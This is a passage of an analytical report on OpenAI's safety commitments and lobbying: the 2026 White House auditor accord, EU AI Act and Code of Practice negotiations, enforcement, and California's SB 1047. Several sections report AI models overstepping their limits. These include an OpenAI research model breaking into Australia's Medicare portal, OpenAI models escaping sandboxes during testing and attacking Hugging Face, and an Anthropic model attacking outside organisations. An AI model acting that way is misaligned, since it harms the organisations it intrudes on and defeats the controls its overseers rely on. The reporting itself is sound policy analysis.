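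The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six signatories met the White House's AI task force. (By then the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.) The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

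These dates are an improvement on 2023, because early in the new year anyone can ask OpenAI whom it has hired. Wang and colleagues had recommended this kind of precision, and also that companies publish a report on what they did to meet each commitment. But the December pledges remain voluntary, and neither the companies nor the White House set a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors will also work for the companies that hire them, whereas CAISI and UK AISI answer to governments, so an audit under the accord could add to government testing but would be a poor replacement for it.

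### What OpenAI told governments, and when

OpenAI has also given the US government safety information that it had not asked for. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

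The companies restricted access to the findings and, consistent with the Charter, are not publishing their methods. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the newer federal standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027.

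The National Security Agency had already confirmed the disclosure on December 2, when it said that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but this is harder to verify because they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the joint statement as part of a coordinated effort by the companies and the administration to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

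Australia's government had a much worse experience. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The model had opened both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* after the government revealed the breach later that month.

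Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and called it unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that he also told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that the incident might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

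How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends partly on when its staff noticed the intrusion. The voluntary agreements of 2023 and 2024 also set no deadline for telling a foreign government that a model had broken into its systems. But the owner of a breached system needs to hear quickly, because only the owner can check properly for damage and fix the weakness. Even if the cooperation pledge is read narrowly, as a promise only to share what OpenAI knows, a long delay in telling the affected government would fall short of it.

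Working relationships may explain the contrast with the cryptography findings. OpenAI had dealt with American and British testers for years and knew whom to call. It also had a stronger incentive to report a discovery that showed its models' abilities than an intrusion that exposed its lack of control over them. Both explanations are guesses, but if either is right, governments without a testing agreement should not count on hearing from OpenAI early.

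OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay before the public learned of the breach. Albanese announced it about two weeks after the company's notification, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to describe delays within the Australian government. In October the White House task force told AI developers to report incidents involving their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

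## What did OpenAI ask the EU to change in the AI Act?

OpenAI must obey the EU AI Act to sell in Europe, whereas it can withdraw from its testing agreements. It began lobbying on the draft Act in 2022, several months before it released ChatGPT.

### How the draft sorted AI systems

The European Commission's 2021 draft had four levels of risk. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allow "high-risk" systems under strict conditions. Chatbots and deepfakes would mostly need only a disclosure that people were dealing with AI, and everything else would face no new duties.

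A system could be high-risk because it was part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose, such as hiring or marking exams, was listed in Annex III. Its provider, the company that put it on the market, had to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The provider also had to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before selling the system, and repeat it after any "substantial modification".

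The classification depended on what a system was for. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a 2020 Commission paper, which looked at whether both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. The approach works for software that ranks job applicants but works badly for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI was selling in 2022, because customers could use the same model to rank applicants or to summarise a novel. GPT-3 would escape the strict rules if only the developer's intentions counted, and it would always be high-risk if every possible use counted.

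Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also found this unsatisfactory. It argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that the draft failed to account for general-purpose systems. It wanted the original developer to share responsibility with the companies that adapt a system to high-risk uses.

### The meetings and the white paper

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early lobbying comes from Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023) reported on the records in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* and published the main document in full.

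Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they wanted to understand the risk framework and how they could help, and they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that officials left the meeting thinking OpenAI feared overregulation, like other large technology companies. The source said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

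In September, OpenAI sent officials at the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. OpenAI cited its Charter in the introduction, praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law, and agreed that oversight of AI had to go beyond industry. Most of the rest listed proposed changes to the Act, several with draft wording.

At a later meeting, on March 31, 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information such as how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that this was true but incomplete, because researchers had shown that carefully written prompts could get around such refusals.

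### The four main requests

**General-purpose systems.** In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed exempting providers of general-purpose systems if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses. A provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would discourage companies from looking for misuse, since a company that never looked would have no such reasons. OpenAI suggested deleting the clause and exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed whether its system could be misused, and took reasonable measures to prevent misuse.

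The objection was a good one, but OpenAI's draft wording would have let a provider keep the exemption even if it knew that customers were misusing its model, as long as its countermeasures were reasonable. The draft also didn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessments.

In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a text without the earlier suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Parliament instead created a category of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their providers would have to prevent illegal content, disclose the use of copyrighted training material and assess risks, among other things. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category.

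The final Act of 2024 kept separate rules for what legislators now called general-purpose AI models and added a stricter class for models with "systemic risk", as *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains. Providers in the stricter class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties itself. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk label for its models but came under binding rules written for companies like it.

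In April 2022 a draft report in Parliament proposed to classify a system as high-risk if it produced text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", with a similar rule for realistic fake audio and video. Since GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could both produce content of this kind, OpenAI warned that the change might make them high-risk by nature. It asked legislators to rely on the draft Act's existing disclosure rules instead, amended if necessary. Those rules could require safeguards such as watermarks, or a way for a provider to confirm that its system had made a given piece of content.

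Parliament left the amendment out of its June 2023 text. The final Act relies on disclosure instead. Providers must mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. OpenAI got the approach it wanted, but it had also offered legislators a workable substitute, and the marking duty resembles the watermarking it had suggested.

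**Safety updates.** OpenAI often changes its models after release, for example to recognise new kinds of hate speech. It feared that each change might count as a substantial modification and require a new conformity assessment. It asked for an exemption for changes that a provider made for safety reasons and did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm later appeared likely, the provider would have to undo the change and have the system reassessed before trying again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that these assessments might not apply to it as a general-purpose provider, though they could apply to applications that it or its customers built.

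Legislators did not grant this exemption. In both the 2023 text and the final Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it in its initial assessment. This helps a company that schedules regular updates to its filters, but not one that makes an unplanned change affecting compliance, even for safety reasons.

**Education and employment.** The draft's high-risk list included systems for assessing students and for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies". One of OpenAI's customers was using GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. OpenAI argued that this use posed little risk because a person made the final decision, and said the same of drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit. It accepted that systems that make hiring decisions, or are a primary input to them, should be high-risk. Its suggested wording was less clear, because it covered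 systems "intended to make" a decision about a person's suitability for a job. A company might have argued that its software only gives advice, even if managers routinely follow the software's ranking.

Parliament's 2023 text limited the high-risk label to listed uses that posed a significant risk of harm, and replaced "advertising vacancies" with placing targeted job advertisements. The final Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those used only for preparatory tasks, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. This exemption applies across Annex III, so it is broader than the changes OpenAI had proposed to two entries.

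Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. In return, the 2024 Act required them to list exempted systems in a public database. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, calls this self-assessment a controversial win for large technology companies.

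OpenAI also asked for a faster way to add newly discovered dangers to the high-risk list, and supported letting the Commission remove uses that had proved safe. Faster additions could have brought more of its customers' products under the strict rules, but the four main requests would all have reduced OpenAI's duties or its customers'.

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI told TIME that it had written the white paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft based on that experience. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. This explanation is plausible because the Commission source had complained of hearing too little about what OpenAI wanted. An invitation to comment makes the white paper straightforward engagement with policymakers, but it doesn't show whether the changes OpenAI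 requested were good.

Two critics read the white paper for Perrigo. Sarah Chander, of the campaign network European Digital Rights, said OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used AI's public benefits to "mask their financial interest" in weaker regulation. Daniel Leufer, of the digital-rights group Access Now, summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He said such companies ask politicians for regulation and boast of their safety work, but refuse when someone suggests making that work the legal minimum.

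Leufer's criticism is partly unfair to the white paper. In its first request, OpenAI offered to make some of its own practices, such as regular misuse assessments, a legal condition for avoiding the high-risk rules. But he was right that the company wanted to make most of the judgements itself. Under its proposals, a provider would decide how likely misuse was, which measures were reasonable, and whether a safety update might hurt anyone.

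Chander's point about money is harder to assess. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in all four requests, but a rule that is expensive for a company can also be badly drafted. The amendment on human-like text, for example, could have covered a program that writes product descriptions for a shoe shop. In the white paper, OpenAI asked for lighter rules while presenting its safeguards as "industry-leading". The public learned of this only because a journalist requested the records.

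### What Altman was telling the public

When TIME published the documents, Altman was already one of the best-known advocates of AI regulation. On May 16, 2023, he told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He then toured foreign capitals, where he repeatedly called for global rules.

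In London later that month, he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it was unable to comply. He soon backed down, saying that OpenAI had no plans to leave and intended to cooperate with the EU.

These positions can be reconciled. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful systems, while OpenAI's white paper concerned GPT-3, which was much weaker than the models he had in mind. A company can also sincerely prefer one kind of regulation to another. But no legislature was close to passing the licensing scheme Altman was promoting, and his company had been privately trying to soften a law that was already far along in the legislative process. Anyone who heard only his speeches would have been misled about what OpenAI wanted from European legislators.

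The white paper proposed amendments that legislators could study and reject on their merits. Altman's remark about leaving Europe also put pressure on them, by warning that Europeans might lose ChatGPT, but it didn't specify which clause to fix. The remark is weak evidence of a deliberate threat, because he may only have been answering honestly about legal risk, and he quickly withdrew it.

### Did OpenAI change the Act?

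"They got what they asked for", Chander said of the amendment on human-like content. That is accurate, and OpenAI also got roughly what it asked for on general-purpose systems and on education and employment. This doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes.

Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to place the strictest duties on companies that choose a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The US government made a similar case in an informal paper in October 2022. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), it warned that suppliers may not know how customers will use a general system, and that applying the risk-management duties to all suppliers would be "very burdensome". France had proposed its exemption before OpenAI sent the white paper, so some governments were already inclined to agree.

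ChatGPT probably did more to shape the final Act than the white paper did. Its popularity after its release in November 2022 surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). This made general-purpose AI much harder for them to leave unregulated, and by June 2023 Parliament had written duties specifically for foundation models.

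A note from an official crediting OpenAI, or a passage copied from its draft, would be better evidence of influence. The closest match is the exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Leufer told Perrigo "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final text shares the white paper's idea of a material effect on a decision but not its wording. OpenAI and several others who wanted this exemption may well have helped persuade legislators to include it.

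### Later lobbying in Brussels

After Parliament's vote, the EU institutions negotiated the final text in the second half of 2023, and the foundation-model rules became the main dispute. That November, Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, described the lobbying in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had travelled to Europe that year to meet top policymakers.

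Vranken wrote that technology companies had privately resisted any regulation of foundation models. That conflicts with OpenAI's statement that it supported the category, but he attributed no specific request to OpenAI. In his account, two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, played a large role. Mistral had put a former French minister, Cédric O, in charge of its EU relations, and he helped turn the French government against the rules. Opposition from France, Germany and Italy then held up the negotiations.

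OpenAI criticized European regulation more openly once the Act was law. In April 2025 it published an economic plan for Europe that urged policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* reported. Although it wanted fewer AI rules for itself, OpenAI sought stricter enforcement against its competitors that September, when it complained to EU competition officials about the power of larger rivals, including its investor Microsoft. It urged the officials to prevent large platforms from locking in customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025).

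In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It included a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products, according to Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025). The Commission also proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted from those rules, which would have removed the main public check on self-assessment.

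In its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), published in January, OpenAI called simplification efforts like the Omnibus "essential" and argued that overlapping requirements could divert resources from safety. It asked for a one-year effort to align the definitions and thresholds in EU digital laws, and wanted new laws to meet "a high bar". It also asked policymakers for some obligations, including a requirement that providers demonstrate effective tools against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI welcomed the easing of deadlines "for local players", but the high-risk rules apply equally to American companies selling in Europe, so the delay does too.

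The evidence that OpenAI shaped the Omnibus is weaker than the evidence about the original Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with industry's requests and found close matches, but they quoted Google, Microsoft, Meta and trade associations, not OpenAI. Meta had asked for a pause in applying the whole Act, and two trade associations wanted the rules to start at least a year after technical standards or guidance were published. The Commission also had practical reasons for a delay, as its consultations had revealed critical bottlenecks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

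Companies and other lobbyists declare their budgets in the EU's Transparency Register. By late 2025, the technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to campaigners' research reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. LobbyControl (2026) found that Amazon then raised its declared budget by €2 million, and Google and Apple raised theirs by €1 million each. These figures show how much support OpenAI's general position had from richer companies, but not how much OpenAI itself spent.

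The EU institutions agreed on the AI part of the Omnibus in May 2026, and it took effect in July. The deadlines for high-risk systems moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EDRi, Chander's network, said in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the agreement weakened the Act and emboldened industry lobbyists. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now had an incentive to release their riskiest systems before the rules applied.

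The delay helps OpenAI mainly when it or its customers build products for high-risk uses. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

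## What did OpenAI accept by signing the EU's Code of Practice?

The AI Act gives little detail about the duties it sets for providers of general-purpose models. Legislators did not specify, for example, which tests the provider of a model with systemic risk must run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. By signing it in 2025, OpenAI agreed to meet its duties under the Act in the ways the Code describes.

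### How the Code works

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders, campaign groups and others, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, coordinated the work. The experts went through three drafts and missed their original May 2025 deadline. The Commission published the final text on July 10.

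The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Companies fill in a standard form documenting each model.
- **Copyright.** They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Safety and security.** They manage the severe risks of the most advanced models. This chapter concerns only a few companies, including OpenAI.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes the Code's aim of helping providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones". The AI Office would therefore have to show a breach of the Act to fine a signatory, although a company that had ignored the Code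 would presumably find it harder to defend itself.

### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, much as OpenAI had promised to do in Seoul. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on the Code to provide a sample for an imaginary developer. OpenAI released the public summary of its own framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, about ten months after announcing that it would sign the Code. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

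Signatories must base their "go/no-go decisions" about developing, using and releasing a model on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, according to the text quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most risks. In the lowest tier for cyberattacks, a model may give about as much help as publicly available resources. In the highest, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after its safeguards exceeds an acceptable level.

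The framework is much less developed for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on what users do with a model, but without tiers, OpenAI has not said how much manipulation risk would stop a release. Most of its tiers for loss of control are provisional.

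Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a signatory must write up its assessment and safeguards in a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, and then keep the report current. The full reports go to the AI Office. OpenAI publishes a selection of the results in the system cards that accompany its major releases, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reports are. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

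The Code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a model, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. In its published framework, OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". It has done more than that in practice, working with UK AISI and with the four research groups it invited in November 2026. Still, OpenAI could stop outside testing without contradicting its framework, so of the two documents, only the Code commits it to such testing.

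Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days of a serious incident, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Under OpenAI's framework, staff investigate an incident, work out whether any law requires a report, and if so, send it to the authorities by the deadline.

Finally, a signatory must protect its models and the hardware they run on from theft and unauthorised release. OpenAI says it uses encryption, staff screening and a rule that several people must approve access to unreleased model weights. It also runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict outside connections by default. Two months after publishing this description, OpenAI disclosed its models' escape and the attack on Hugging Face. The description may have been accurate, because real controls can fail, but the escape gave the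 Commission an obvious reason to ask how well they worked.

### The announcement and its requests

OpenAI announced on July 11, 2025, one day after the Code was published, that it intended to sign. Its only condition was that the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, formally approve the published version. This protected OpenAI from late changes to the text. The Commission and the Board later confirmed that the Code was adequate.

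OpenAI used most of its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, to argue for changes in European policy. It complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and called on the EU to "flip the script" in favour of people who build things. It asked European governments to make compliance as simple as possible for start-ups and small businesses, and to give investors in AI infrastructure long-term certainty. It also asked the EU to examine how its rules might affect the speed of AI adoption and the supply of energy and training data. The mention of training data probably referred to copyright and privacy law, so OpenAI was questioning some of Europe's rules while promising to follow a code about them.

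OpenAI was also seeking business in Europe. It had applied to join groups bidding to build "AI gigafactories", large data centres promoted by the EU. It offered to work with governments on ChatGPT for schools and AI for public services, and to help raise national funds for start-ups. OpenAI did not make its signature conditional on any of this, but the announcement was lobbying and marketing as much as a safety commitment. Officials who read it would have understood that OpenAI hoped for goodwill in return.

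### Was OpenAI the first American company to sign?

OpenAI has made two different claims about being first. In August 2025, its policy chief wrote to California's governor that it had become the first US AI company to "announce our intent to sign" the Code (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). By June 2026, OpenAI was saying publicly that it had been "the first US company to sign".

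The earlier claim holds up well, at least among leading developers. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, reported that OpenAI was the second leading AI company to commit, after France's Mistral. Google followed at the end of July. (Lehane did get the date wrong, placing the month-old announcement in the previous week.)

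The later claim may also be true, but announcing an intention first doesn't prove it. The Commission announced the first group of signatories together on August 1, and its list is alphabetical and gives no dates. Kroet (2025) put that group at about 26 companies.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

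### Did lobbying weaken the text?

When Google agreed to sign the Code, it wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the Code did at the start. It said it was still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that might slow approvals, and demands that could expose trade secrets.

So the text moved closer to what at least one large developer wanted while the experts were drafting it. That doesn't show whether the Code became weaker, because a company may prefer a later draft that requires less or one that is clearer and requires about the same, and Google's general praise is consistent with either reason. It also doesn't show that Google, or anyone else in the industry, caused the changes.

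OpenAI has been vaguer about what it sought in the Code. In 2025 it wrote that its safety work had been instrumental in informing "a workable Code of Practice", and its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says it "contributed to and endorsed" the Code. Neither statement mentions which clauses OpenAI wanted to add, soften or remove. This matters because OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the AI Act turned out to be more critical of the draft than its public statements suggested. Without OpenAI's comments on the Code's drafts, outsiders can't check whether its private requests matched its public support this time.

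### Why OpenAI signed

One explanation is that OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the duties behind the Code applied whether or not it signed. OpenAI also presented the Code as reinforcing measures it had already pioneered, such as its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that it first published in 2023.

Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI did not sign two of its chapters, even though both companies faced the same law as OpenAI. They evidently saw disadvantages in signing. The Code is more specific than the AI Act about outside evaluators and reporting deadlines, which gives the AI Office a clear standard to apply when a signatory falls short.

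OpenAI also had a lot to gain from legal certainty, including knowing in advance which documents the regulator expects. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), EU countries are among OpenAI's largest markets for subscribers and business customers, and the company saw the Code as a practical way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region.

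Another benefit of signing is influence over how the Code is applied. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently, and companies that didn't sign presumably have less say in how officials interpret it. Signing also gave OpenAI an argument to use in California, where within weeks Lehane was asking the state to treat signatories as compliant with the state's own rules.

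The best explanation seems to be that OpenAI signed to gain legal certainty while giving up little. It may also have sincerely accepted oversight, and a promise made out of self-interest can still be useful if a regulator enforces it. But sincerity would be easier to see when officials asked for something OpenAI would rather not provide, and for the first year they had no power to compel it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

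On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand information, inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that withholds information or gives misleading answers also risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

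OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public less than two weeks before these powers began, and there are two accounts of how the EU learned of it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Both accounts may be right if the notice came after the blog post, or if the Commission received the notice and did not tell Parliament. By July 31, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose model had also attacked outside organisations (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

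The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). OpenAI may not have been among them. The Commission did not name the recipients, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

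In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This counts somewhat against OpenAI, because a company that promised active cooperation should have been able to satisfy the regulator without a legal demand. It isn't damning, though, because neither side has published the documents, and an agency using new powers for the first time may want formal answers regardless of what it has already received.

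The Commission's questions concerned matters central to the safety chapter. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Checking the answers will take staff and expertise. Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about evaluation results.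 OpenAI's framework is an example of the problem, since the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides what risk is acceptable.

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that OpenAI broke the Act or failed to follow the Code.

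A case against OpenAI would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though some lawyers dispute that reading. OpenAI's own framework helps the Commission a little, because in it OpenAI accepts that its risk assessments cover some models deployed only internally, where a model might get around human oversight. But a model being tested is not necessarily deployed, so the Commission may have to establish how far its authority covers internal testing before deciding whether OpenAI met its commitments.

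## Why did OpenAI oppose California's SB 1047?

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models instead. It opposed the bill outright, whereas in Brussels it had asked for changes to a law that was likely to pass in some form. SB 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have made California the first US state to place binding duties on AI developers to prevent catastrophes.

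### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Wiener's office said the covered models would be substantially more powerful than any existing at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The bill therefore mainly concerned OpenAI's future products.

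SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

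Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down
- publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to promptly stop the training and switch off every copy of the model under its control

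SB 1047 would have required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm and to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside firm for a yearly audit.

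The bill barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

The Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and fines. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum fines were $20 million and $60 million. These fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

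### What the August amendments removed

Wiener had softened the bill on August 15, partly at the suggestion of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. They also removed perjury charges for false safety certifications and fines for violations that caused no harm or imminent risk. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance".

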